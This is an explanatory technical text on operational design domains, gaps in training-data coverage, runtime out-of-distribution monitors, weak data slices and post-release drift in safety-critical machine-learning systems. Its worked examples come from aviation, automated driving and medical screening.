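In Kaakai and colleagues' example of an inlier, a scaling error changes the recorded altitude of a point at Mach 0.35 from 20,000 ft to 2,000 ft. The system may then produce a control value suited to 20,000 ft at an altitude within the take-off envelope. The true circumstances are outside O, but the recorded numbers are inside it, so checking them will not reveal the error.

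### Effects and mitigations

Kaakai and colleagues divide each category further by whether the developers used the data in training and by which layer's ODD the data belong to. For each combination, they list requirements, remedies and possible effects on the system. The main entries are as follows.

| Data met in operation | Possible effect | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, used in training | poor performance on particular known inputs | recognise these inputs, then filter them, replace their values or switch to another function |
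| Nominal, not used in training | poor performance in some regions of the ODD | detect these regions, monitor drift in the data, check the range of outputs |
| Edge and feasible corner cases, not used in training | malfunction of the model | monitor extreme values, protect the flight envelope, switch to another function |
| Inside the constituent's ODD, outside the model's | malfunction of the model if it processes them | keep them from the model and process them another way |
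| Outside the constituent's ODD | malfunction of the constituent | filter them in the surrounding subsystem and use an alternative function |
| Inliers | wrong response or malfunction | compare independent, dissimilar inputs |
| Novelty data | wrong response or malfunction | identify the missing parameter during development, check the range of outputs |

A model can fail on inputs from its own training set because training seldom removes every error. The developers know from their tests which of these inputs still get a wrong answer, and if exactly the same inputs can recur in service, the system can check for them. Exact repeats are plausible when the input is a few rounded numbers, but hardly for camera images, which almost never repeat pixel for pixel.

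For take-offs below sea level, the design needs one requirement that keeps these inputs from reaching the model and another that the constituent receive and process them. If the designers write only the first, the aircraft will filter out the inputs correctly but have no response to them.

Outliers that should have been permitted, such as the freighter's take-off, need a different remedy. Developers should analyse the outliers from service and enlarge the ODD where necessary. Until then, such data must stay out of the training set, along with inliers and novelty data, because they are not part of the intended function.

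Kaakai and colleagues based the table on engineering analysis and give no failure rates for its rows. They describe the entries as examples and expect validation to come largely from agreement in the standards committee, supported by trial uses in collision avoidance, flight termination and the spacing of aircraft on approach. The table also has no separate row for the coverage gap, because its categories are defined relative to the ODD rather than the in-distribution region. A nominal input that closely resembles the training data therefore falls in the same row as one that resembles none of it.

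### Why a missing parameter escapes the check

The take-off example omits air temperature. Sound travels faster in warmer air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. If the training data all came from a cooler environment, a Mach number recorded on a hot day may be within the training range but correspond to a higher airspeed than it did in training. At Kaakai and colleagues' novelty point, Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft, the model gives the response appropriate to Mach 0.225 at the same altitude.

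These numbers are illustrative. At a fixed airspeed, Mach number is inversely proportional to the square root of absolute temperature. Temperature alone could explain the difference between 0.3 and 0.225 only if the absolute temperature were about 1.8 times as high, which does not happen at any airport. A real error from this cause would be smaller and probably harder to notice.

A monitor that checks the listed parameters accepts or rejects each input based only on Mach number and altitude. Suppose a take-off on a cold morning and another on a hot afternoon have the same Mach number and altitude, but the model's response is right only in the morning. The monitor receives the same two numbers both times, so it must accept both or reject both, whatever thresholds it uses and however accurate its speed and altitude sensors are.

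Test coverage does not reveal a missing parameter either. The developers could divide the permitted region into a fine grid, test every cell and report full coverage, although every test took place in winter. EASA asks applicants to demonstrate "completeness", but they can only demonstrate it relative to the parameters they thought of.

Kaakai and colleagues argue that if a monitor could detect novelty data, the designers would have included the relevant feature in the ODD, and the data would no longer count as novelty. This is almost true by definition, and it applies most clearly to checks on listed parameters. Suppose the sign recogniser's ODD does not mention illuminated signs that flicker, so that some frames show only half of the numeral. The ODD check passes because light, rain and speed are all within range. A monitor that examines the image might still reject the half numeral. If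 the take-off model's only inputs are Mach number and altitude, such a monitor has little to examine.

The effects are sometimes easier to detect than the cause. If the model responds to a hot take-off with a control value outside the permitted range, an output check can reject it and switch to another function. The check would not catch a wrong value inside the range.

Once engineers discover that temperature matters, they can either limit the ODD to cool air, which makes hot take-offs outliers, or collect data from hot airports and make such take-offs nominal. A missing parameter can also cause the opposite mistake, in which the ODD excludes valid data. For example, adding take-off weight might let the engineers permit Mach 0.5 for freighters while keeping the limit at 0.4 for lighter aircraft.

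### A membership region learned from data

Hand-written ranges are especially poor at expressing how parameters depend on one another. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* takes these dependencies from recorded operations. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. For any other condition x, anchor number i supplies a local affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. The total affinity is

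α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

where N is the number of anchors. The condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. If only two anchors are near enough to matter and they supply 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The curves are wide where anchors lie close together and narrow around isolated ones, so a single stray recording adds little to the region.

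To set ζ, developers hold back some recordings and decide what share of similar conditions the region may wrongly exclude, for example 10%. They can also supply conditions that must stay outside the region. The algorithm then narrows the curves that contribute most at those points until the affinity at each falls below a set limit.

The paper's aviation test uses the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. At the threshold for 10% false exclusion, more than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. However, the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the points inside the ODD, respectively.

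These losses are far above 10% because the 10% applies to conditions distributed as they are in the recordings. Half of the validation points were sampled uniformly from slightly enlarged parameter ranges, which include large parts of the ODD that the recordings do not cover. The method is cautious in those parts, which is desirable in a monitor, but a system that rejects half of its permitted conditions may be of little use.

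The learned region can leave out hollows in the data. The convex hull, a common alternative, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. When the researchers excluded one part of the vertical system's data, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that part. The learned region accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the algorithm was given points from that part as conditions to exclude.

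The method assumes that the recordings show acceptable operation. If pilots often fly in a dangerous condition, that condition falls inside the region unless someone marks it for exclusion. The researchers accept this limitation and have not tested the method on mislabelled records or on a shift between development and service.

Learning the ODD from recordings also assumes that someone has chosen the parameters. If the recordings contain only Mach number and altitude, hot and cold take-offs fall on the same point of the learned region, as they do in the hand-written ODD. Adding every parameter that might matter would require far more data. In a five-dimensional test with sparse data and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the learned region and the true ODD was at most 3% with the default curve width and up to 59% with another width.

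### A probability distribution over conditions

A region defines which conditions the system may meet but not how often it meets them, and test results depend on both. The recogniser's error rate, for example, depended on its share of rare signs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an invented classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%, although both cover every kind of animal in the ODD.

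Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every class of conditions. The developer first builds an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur and their properties. For an automatic train, the ontology might include the category of track, the sharpness of curves, and the type, state and distance of signals. The developer then divides each property into a few ranges, which splits the ODD into classes. Each class is an abstract test case.

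There are too many combinations to write a probability for each by hand, so the developer gives the overall frequency of each option and describes dependencies as functions, for example that summer is usually warmer than winter. Algorithms then fill in the rest to produce a Bayesian network, a graph that breaks one large joint distribution into smaller conditional ones. The network would supply the "distribution" that EASA wants alongside the range of each parameter.

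With such a distribution, a claim of 99.9% accuracy has a definite meaning, and testers can calculate when to stop testing. In the simplest setup, they draw test cases at random from the distribution, and each one passes or fails. If the true failure probability were 0.1%, the chance of n passes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. So 2,995 straight passes support the claim at the usual 95% confidence.

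A dangerous condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases would appear on average 0.3 times in such a test, so the testers could finish without seeing it. They can instead include extra cases of rare conditions and weight the results by how often each condition really occurs, as the two testers could have done with their cats and dogs.

The approach depends on a "uniformity hypothesis", which requires developers to keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any input in the same class. Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly achieve this systematically and recommends making the model as fine as possible. He reports that in his earlier experiments even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial test selection, which covers combinations of properties regardless of how often they occur.

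The hypothesis could also help find a missing parameter. If one class of take-offs fails more often in July than in January, its inputs are not uniform, and an engineer has reason to check whether temperature is the missing parameter. This works only if the testers recorded the date of each take-off.

The frequencies must also stay roughly correct in service. An ODD check that tests one frame at a time cannot detect a change in them, because every frame is still permitted. To detect it, someone has to compare records from many journeys.

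### A model with no stated ODD

Developers usually release general-purpose AI models, which answer almost any request in text or images, without a list of operating conditions. Khlaaf (Trail of Bits, 2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes the models' safety impossible to evaluate in practice, because each of their many applications has its own risks. She proposes describing an ODD and carrying out a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

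Her taxonomy has five categories. "Application" names the field, such as law or human health. "Users" also includes the people whose data the system processes and those who are supposed to oversee it. "Vector" covers the parts through which harm can arise, from training data to the user interface. The other two are protected characteristics, such as age or disability, and assets, such as data and money. Assessors consider every subcategory, even if it does not look risky, and rate each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity.

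Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise discharge letters. The ODD might specify letters in English about adult patients and require a doctor to check every summary. If the hospital also wants the model to recommend doses, that use needs another assessment, because dosing errors would arise differently and could do more harm.

One objection is that nobody can put bounds on open-ended use. Customers want a general-purpose model partly because they don't have to list their tasks in advance, and its developer may not know what they will build with it. Similarly, the driving standard ISO 34503 describes the ODD of a level 5 vehicle as unlimited.

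Khlaaf answers by comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. No standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle in every domain. She therefore considers it unproductive to demand that evaluators first address every conceivable task. In September 2026, EASA similarly suggested that aviation authorities ask an applicant what task the system supports, where its operational domain ends and what it should not be used for.

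This answer is convincing when the hospital buys a letter summariser, because the hospital can state the use and take responsibility for it, but it is weaker once the system is running. An aircraft remains the type the authority certified, whereas a doctor can change the summariser's application by typing a question about a dose into the same window. Whether that question is inside the ODD depends on its meaning, which can't be given a numerical range as altitude or speed can. An assessor can use Khlaaf's categories to decide where to look for hazards, but "human health" is not a limit that a runtime monitor can check. The hospital would probably need a second learned model to judge the requests, and that model would need its own ODD.

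A supplier who offers the same model to everyone for any purpose has no single use to describe. If the supplier states no limits, no failure can count as out-of-ODD.

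## Inside the ODD and inside the training distribution

A clean 30 sign in Munich in June is the easiest case for the recogniser. The written ODD permits the conditions, and the training set contains thousands of similar photographs. This zone is the overlap of O and T. Most of the test evidence comes from it, and the network should perform best here, though it will still make mistakes.

### The expected behaviour

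The requirement in this zone combines a maximum error rate with the developers' confidence that the network meets it, such as "at most 1% of labels are wrong, with 95% confidence". The 95% describes the strength of the test evidence, not the confidence that the network attaches to a label. If testers draw 10,000 signs at random from this zone and find 80 wrong labels, the result supports the claim. Finding 95 wrong labels would not support it, even though 0.95% is below 1%, because a network with a true error rate slightly above 1% could easily make that few errors by chance.

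The acceptable error rate for a single image can be surprisingly high. Ganesh Pai derives one in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for an aircraft braking system whose camera looks for No Entry signs during taxiing. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so a failure takes 7 misses. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum over k from 7 to 12 of

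C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 images. The sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of what the assessment allows. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of images, which would be a poor score for a system that relied on a single image.

### A weak slice behind a good average

A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, such as small signs at dusk. Suppose the recogniser has an overall error rate of 1%, and small signs at dusk make up 2% of its inputs but have an error rate of 20%. If r is the error rate on everything else, then

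0.01 = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × r

so r is about 0.6%. In a test with 100,000 signs, the network would make 1,000 mistakes, 400 of them on the 2,000 small signs at dusk. The average can even improve while the slice stays as bad as before. If the developers halve the error rate on all other signs, the overall rate falls to 0.7%, but someone who commutes at dusk still gets a wrong label for one small sign in five.

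Such a slice can lie outside the coverage gap, because the training set may contain plenty of small signs at dusk that the network has failed to learn. Abrecht and colleagues warn that average scores can hide such weaknesses, especially if the test set contains too many easy cases, such as large objects in full view. They recommend additional test sets for particular slices, and these sets do not have to be random samples of the ODD.

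### Finding and testing slices

Finding weak slices is difficult because most test images lack full descriptions. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, to supply them. They start with properties that an ODD for pedestrian detection might list, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion (how much of the person is hidden by something else). They then cut each pedestrian out of the test images and use CLIP to select the best-fitting description wherever the dataset lacks one. The resulting table has one row per pedestrian, listing these properties and whether the network under test missed that person. A search algorithm then examines all single properties and pairs of properties and ranks the slices by error rate and size.

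CLIP makes mistakes too, and they make weak slices look better than they are. Suppose a sign recogniser has an error rate of 20% on partly hidden signs and 1% on others. Of the signs that CLIP marks as partly hidden, only 60% really are. The error rate in the marked group is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1%, or 12.4%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

e = (e₁q₀ − e₀(1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

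where e₁ and e₀ are the error rates in the marked and unmarked groups, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of each group that CLIP described correctly. If q₀ is 99%, e₀ is 1.19% and the formula recovers the true 20%. It assumes that the network's mistakes do not depend on CLIP's, which the researchers found was not always true. They estimate the shares by checking 60 samples of each property by hand.

The researchers first tested the method on 202,599 portraits of celebrities that already had human descriptions. An image classifier recognised the subject as a person in 94.44% of them, and the seven weakest slices the method found all involved hats. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The rate estimated from CLIP's descriptions alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected estimate was 69%, higher than the true rate of 51%. The researchers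 consider overestimating the error rate safer than underestimating it.

They then applied the method to published driving models, after removing pedestrians who appeared very small in the image. The table shows the worst of the top five slices for two of the models. The average error rates and the last column are calculated from their published figures.

| Driving dataset | Average error | Share of pedestrians in the slice | Error in the slice | Error elsewhere |
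|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 5.7% | 14.2% | 22.1% | about 3.0% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 9.2% | 10.5% | about 0.6% |

In both cases, a small part of the data accounts for more than half of the missed pedestrians. A third model, for railway scenes, had a corrected error rate of 100% in its worst slice, but the published figures imply two different averages for it (54% and 64%), so this result is hard to interpret.

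Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recur in the descriptions of the weak slices for the two road models, but these descriptions are uncertain. In the hand check on Cityscapes, only 55% of the pedestrians whom CLIP described as dark-skinned were dark-skinned. Searching many slices also produces false alarms. Nine properties with two values each give 162 slices of one or two properties, and even if none were weak, a statistical test at the usual 5% level would flag about eight. A developer should therefore treat a slice found this way as a hypothesis and test it on new images with human labels.

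The search covers only properties that someone has listed, so, like an ODD with a missing parameter, it overlooks any that were left out. Other methods group images by a network's internal features and can find weaknesses that nobody listed. One of them, Spotlight, found a group of portraits with an error rate of 92%, but it did not describe what the portraits had in common, which leaves the developer unsure what new photographs to collect.

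Designers can also define slices in advance by dividing the ODD into sub-ODDs, for example by light, rain and distance to the sign, and setting an error limit for each. A random test set of 10,000 signs would contain only about 200 from a sub-ODD that makes up 2% of inputs, so testers have to collect extra examples from it. If the network fails there, the supplier can retrain it with more examples or remove the sub-ODD from the ODD. Removing the sub-ODD helps only if the car can detect when it is in it.

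### Errors that last for several frames

Pai's calculation treats the 12 images as independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. A branch that hides part of a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. If the network missed 10% of signs in all 12 images and found the others every time, it would still miss 10% of images on average. The probability of failure would then be 10%, or 500 times what the safety assessment allows.

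A milder case also exceeds the target. Suppose the network misses 60% of images for 5% of signs and about 7.4% for the rest, which again averages 10%. For the difficult signs, the probability of missing at least 7 of 12 images is about 67%, so the system fails on more than 3% of all signs. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirement and asks developers to verify the system on realistic sequences. This verification is essential because a network can meet the limit per image and still fail more than 160 times as often as the safety target allows.

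The number of consecutive missed detections matters because later components keep information from earlier frames. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) with a stopped car ahead, the tracker loses the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the simulations ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

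Abrecht and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a network detects an object only sporadically although the scene barely changes. A tracker can bridge short gaps, but not a long run of misses. *TRIM* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks a detector's internal activity over several frames, rather than one at a time, for warning signs of missed objects.

Many perception errors have little effect on driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. These percentages depend on where the thresholds are set, and the researchers do not regard the ratings as a substitute for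 testing the whole driving system.

### Ambiguous and adversarial inputs

Some familiar inputs do not contain enough information for a reliable answer. For example, a distant sign could be a 30 or an 80. Abrecht and colleagues give another example, an almost completely hidden pedestrian whom a single type of sensor may never detect reliably. The network's confidence should be low for such inputs.

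This correct response can be mistaken for a sign of unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) examines photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, that show several objects and so have more than one valid label. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these than about its other photographs. Using this uncertainty to separate the multi-object photographs from photographs of unknown kinds of object scored only around 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A car that treats every uncertain label as out-of-distribution would therefore wrongly flag many ordinary but ambiguous scenes.

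An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the network fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. In Abrecht and colleagues' example, a printed patch in the scene makes a detector miss a stop sign. A sticker on a sign in Munich is clearly inside the ODD, but sources disagree about whether it is inside T. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes adversarial in-distribution inputs from unaltered out-of-distribution ones, whereas other researchers count every attack as out-of-distribution. If T is defined by density, the answer depends on the threshold and on how much the alteration changes the image.

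An error rate from random testing gives no assurance against an attacker, who can search for a rare sticker that causes an error. Developers can include altered images in training, but Abrecht and colleagues note that this may lower performance on normal images or weaken resistance to other kinds of corruption.

### Confident mistakes

If the recogniser mislabels a sign with low confidence, the car can disregard the label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that correct labels tend to have higher softmax values than wrong ones, in tasks from image classification to speech recognition. A threshold on confidence can therefore catch many errors, but not all. Suppose the recogniser makes 1,000 mistakes on 100,000 signs, and 700 of those mistakes have a confidence below 0.9. If the car ignores labels below 0.9, it still acts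 on the other 300 wrong labels.

The hardest errors to catch in this zone are those the network makes with high confidence, because the conditions are permitted and the image looks familiar. Inliers, which are recorded values that look normal because of an error such as a wrong unit, are hard to catch for a similar reason. To detect either kind of error, the car needs a second source of information, such as a map or another sensor.

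### The model-scope argument

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues, who defined the model scope F, make a general argument from errors of this kind. A runtime monitor is there to stop wrong predictions, and being in-distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct one. Yet many researchers judge monitors by how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A distribution monitor would reject the gantry sign that the recogniser reads correctly, making the system less available, and would let through a common sign that the recogniser misreads.

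They also object that any cut-off for T is arbitrary. They progressively brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. None of these steps is an obvious place for the cut-off, whereas anyone with the correct labels can check whether a prediction is right.

Their experiments used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new kinds of object, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

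In the first experiment, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect distribution monitor by using the known origin of each image. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected. For new kinds of object, where the network is always wrong and the monitor should do best, median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half the scenarios. For altered images and attacks, recall was lower and the monitor also rejected many correct predictions.

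The monitor's recall depends on the mix of images. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The perfect monitor, which rejects only the unfamiliar images, catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, a recall of 95%. With 100 unfamiliar images, which is closer to ordinary driving, it catches 100 of 600 errors, a recall of 17%. The argument is therefore stronger in service than in the experiment, because most errors may come from familiar inputs when unfamiliar ones are rare.

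The second experiment compared six real monitors. Two compare the network's internal features with those from training, and four use its output scores. Their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, for example, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. In a third experiment, the researchers fitted a simple version of this monitor without the training images that the network had misclassified. Its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its average precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent, and it required almost no extra work.

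*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also shows that detector rankings can depend on which inputs count as acceptable. It compared a detector that uses the highest softmax value with one called GradNorm, measuring how many inputs each wrongly accepts when set to accept 95% of those it should. The softmax detector was 27.54% worse when every familiar image counted as acceptable, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified ones did.

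Li and colleagues also find a mismatch. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label to choose, not whether the input is familiar. When they set detectors based on output scores to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Guérin and colleagues say that most existing detectors can be reused to catch errors, while Li and colleagues say that no small change will make these detectors good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Both claims can be true, because a confidence threshold may detect errors fairly well but still be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Neither paper's image tests involve driving, so the size of the effect on a road is unknown.

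### Why a distribution test is still useful

A good reply to the model-scope argument is that the car cannot check membership of F when it reads a sign, because it does not have the correct answer. A monitor can only use what it can observe, such as the image and the network's internal features and confidence. Similarity to the training data is one of the few clues available. Guérin and colleagues' account is compatible with this reply, because they describe the two goals as different ways of evaluating monitors, and the monitors themselves work the same way under both.

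A distribution test can also warn that a measured error rate may no longer apply. The recogniser's 1% error rate was measured on a sample of familiar inputs, and it applies only as long as the car keeps meeting inputs like those. Pai notes that the probability of a miss may change if the input distribution drifts. A distribution test can detect this drift without any correct labels.

Guérin and colleagues are therefore right that a monitor should be scored by the errors it lets through, which developers can count during testing because they have the correct labels. A distribution test is still worth running in operation, because it can signal that the 1% figure may no longer hold when frost covers the signs in the recogniser's first winter. But it cannot lower the error rate on familiar inputs, because it will accept a common sign that the network has misread on a clear day.

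## Inside the ODD but outside the training distribution

The illuminated gantry sign and the rare German sign both lie in the coverage gap. The recogniser reads the gantry sign correctly and misreads the rare one, but the supplier could not have predicted this from its test results. The written ODD includes German roads in daylight, so the driver may rely on the function there and the safety claim applies there, but the error rate was measured on signs that resemble the training photographs. An ODD check does not flag either sign, because every listed condition is within its permitted range. Abrecht and colleagues note that a steady supply of unfamiliar inputs makes errors more likely, even if the network gets some of them right.

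### Possible responses and their costs

The network may generalise, as it does with the gantry sign. The car then keeps its full function and does not need to detect the gap in the training data. But safety depends on a success rate that nobody has measured. A supplier who hears of no problems for a year may conclude that the gap is harmless, when in fact the cars have encountered few of the missing signs.

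The car can also degrade, meaning it continues with reduced function. It might drive more slowly and ignore any label that would raise its speed. This protects people near a school, but a car doing 60 km/h on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it.

The system can also hand over to the driver, or to a conventional function such as the look-up table in the take-off example. A driver needs time to take over, and at 100 km/h the car passes a sign about two seconds after it becomes readable at 60 metres. Frequent handovers also remove much of the reason for having the machine-learning function.

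Finally, the recogniser can refuse to give a label. The car then has no speed-limit reading for that stretch of road, and if the sign was a stop sign, the car may not stop. Refusing also discards correct answers. When Dario and colleagues added slight noise to runway images, their distribution monitor rejected nearly all of them, including the two-thirds that the detector had handled correctly.

The car can degrade, hand over or refuse only if it detects that it is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. Otherwise the network's label goes straight to the speed control, whether the label is right or wrong.

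### Rare combinations

Much of the gap probably consists of ordinary conditions in unusual combinations. Suppose the recogniser's ODD has ten conditions, such as rain, light, type of road and size of sign, and the supplier divides each into five values. This gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations, and a set of 100,000 photographs could cover at most about 1% of them. An eleventh condition with five values would raise the number to almost 49 million.

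Real photographs fill far fewer cells because most of them show common conditions. If low sun, a wet road and a partly hidden sign each occur independently in 5% of images, all three occur together in about 12 of 100,000 images. Adding a fourth independent condition, also at 5%, lowers the expected number to about 0.6. Collecting more data at random is therefore a slow way to fill these cells.

The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a network does not need a photograph from every cell. If rain changes the image in much the same way on a motorway as on a country road, the network can apply what it learned on one to the other. The dangerous cells are those where conditions interact. The recogniser may cope with low sun and a wet road separately, but not with the glare when the sun reflects off the water. The typical failure mode is a missed or misread sign that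 engineers did not predict from testing each condition separately and then find hard to reproduce.

### Biased samples, synthetic images and new sensors

Sampling bias leaves gaps that more data of the same kind will not fill. The supplier's cars could photograph signs around Munich for ten summers without recording frost. Hodge and colleagues add that some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect. These gaps cause systematic failures. Abrecht and colleagues point out that pedestrians who walk outnumber wheelchair users, so a detector trained on street scenes sees fewer examples of wheelchair users and may miss them repeatedly. Adding examples of an underrepresented group can help but may also change the network's performance on other groups.

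Developers often use synthetic images to fill gaps in the training data, because a simulator can produce any sign in any weather with a correct label. The network may then learn features of the simulator, such as unusually clean edges, that real images lack. This will probably lower its accuracy on real images in general, and testing on images from the same simulator will not reveal the problem.

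Synthetic training data can also improve performance at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model whose area under the curve (AUC) on external data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 after developers added synthetic images to its training data. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the disease higher than a random case without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Synthetic training data are easier to defend when the model is tested on real data.

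A new sensor can shift every input at once. Suppose the supplier replaces the recogniser's camera with one that has stronger contrast. The roads, weather, signs and ODD are the same, but no image looks quite as it did in training. The network's scores may then all move in the same direction. If a later component compares them with a fixed threshold, the system usually fails by producing many false alarms or many misses, depending on the direction. Training on images from several cameras can reduce this sensitivity.

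### A runway detector with fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on their runway detector, which they had trained only on synthetic images. They took 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data, and altered them in five ways at three levels of severity. They counted an error when the detector missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the unaltered images.

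| Alteration | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Even the thickest fog raised the error rate by less than 50%, while heavy camera noise quadrupled it. The written ODD excludes fog but sets no limits on camera noise or focus. An aircraft with a noisy camera on a clear day is therefore inside the written ODD but outside the training distribution, and the detector did worst under these conditions.

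The levels are not comparable across rows, because "large" fog is not necessarily as likely or as extreme as "large" noise. Some test images also lie outside the permitted approach path even before alteration, so the percentages combine results from more than one zone. The alterations are also artificial, and an effect applied to a finished image may not reproduce the way real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The experiment is good evidence that modest image changes can cause many errors, but its percentages cannot be used to predict the error rate on a foggy approach.

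### The same medical use at new hospitals

In medicine, a model's intended use plays much the same role as an ODD. It might specify the patients, such as women who attend breast screening, but not the X-ray machines.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system in two phases. In the first, the researchers ran it on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader, a difference within the 5% margin the researchers had set. Cancers that appeared during the 39 months of follow-up presumably counted as missed, which would help explain why both detection rates are low.

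In the second phase, the system ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The intended use had not changed, but the researchers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, the score above which the system flags a mammogram. A comparison with human readers on more than 100,000 mammograms had not been enough to set the threshold for live use.

An unsuitable threshold can greatly increase the number of patients recalled. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a regional programme in the UK that applied a vendor's threshold to its own mammograms. The system would have recalled 48.3% of women for further examination, compared with 13.0% after local calibration. A hospital has to check cancer detection as well as the recall rate, because a lower recall rate does not show that the system still finds the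 cancers.

False alarms may be a more common failure than missed cases at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly clear) fell by up to 24%, while their sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they detect) stayed above 85% in most external tests.

Changing the decision threshold cannot fix every loss of performance. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the model was worse at ranking patients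 by risk, and a new threshold would not have corrected that.

Retraining the model at each hospital is a more thorough remedy. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version of Epic's model uses local training, while the first had fixed coefficients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and only a small share of alerts were correct. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic also changed the type of model.

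### Drift after release

The coverage gap can grow after release even if nobody changes the ODD or the network. In the UK programme, local calibration had reduced the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. The programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

Such upgrades are probably common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 machines from 28 medical physics departments, covering most of the UK screening programme, and found a range of software versions, image settings and dose levels. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI systems, but it suggests that a hospital's equipment may differ from the older machines that produced a vendor's training images.

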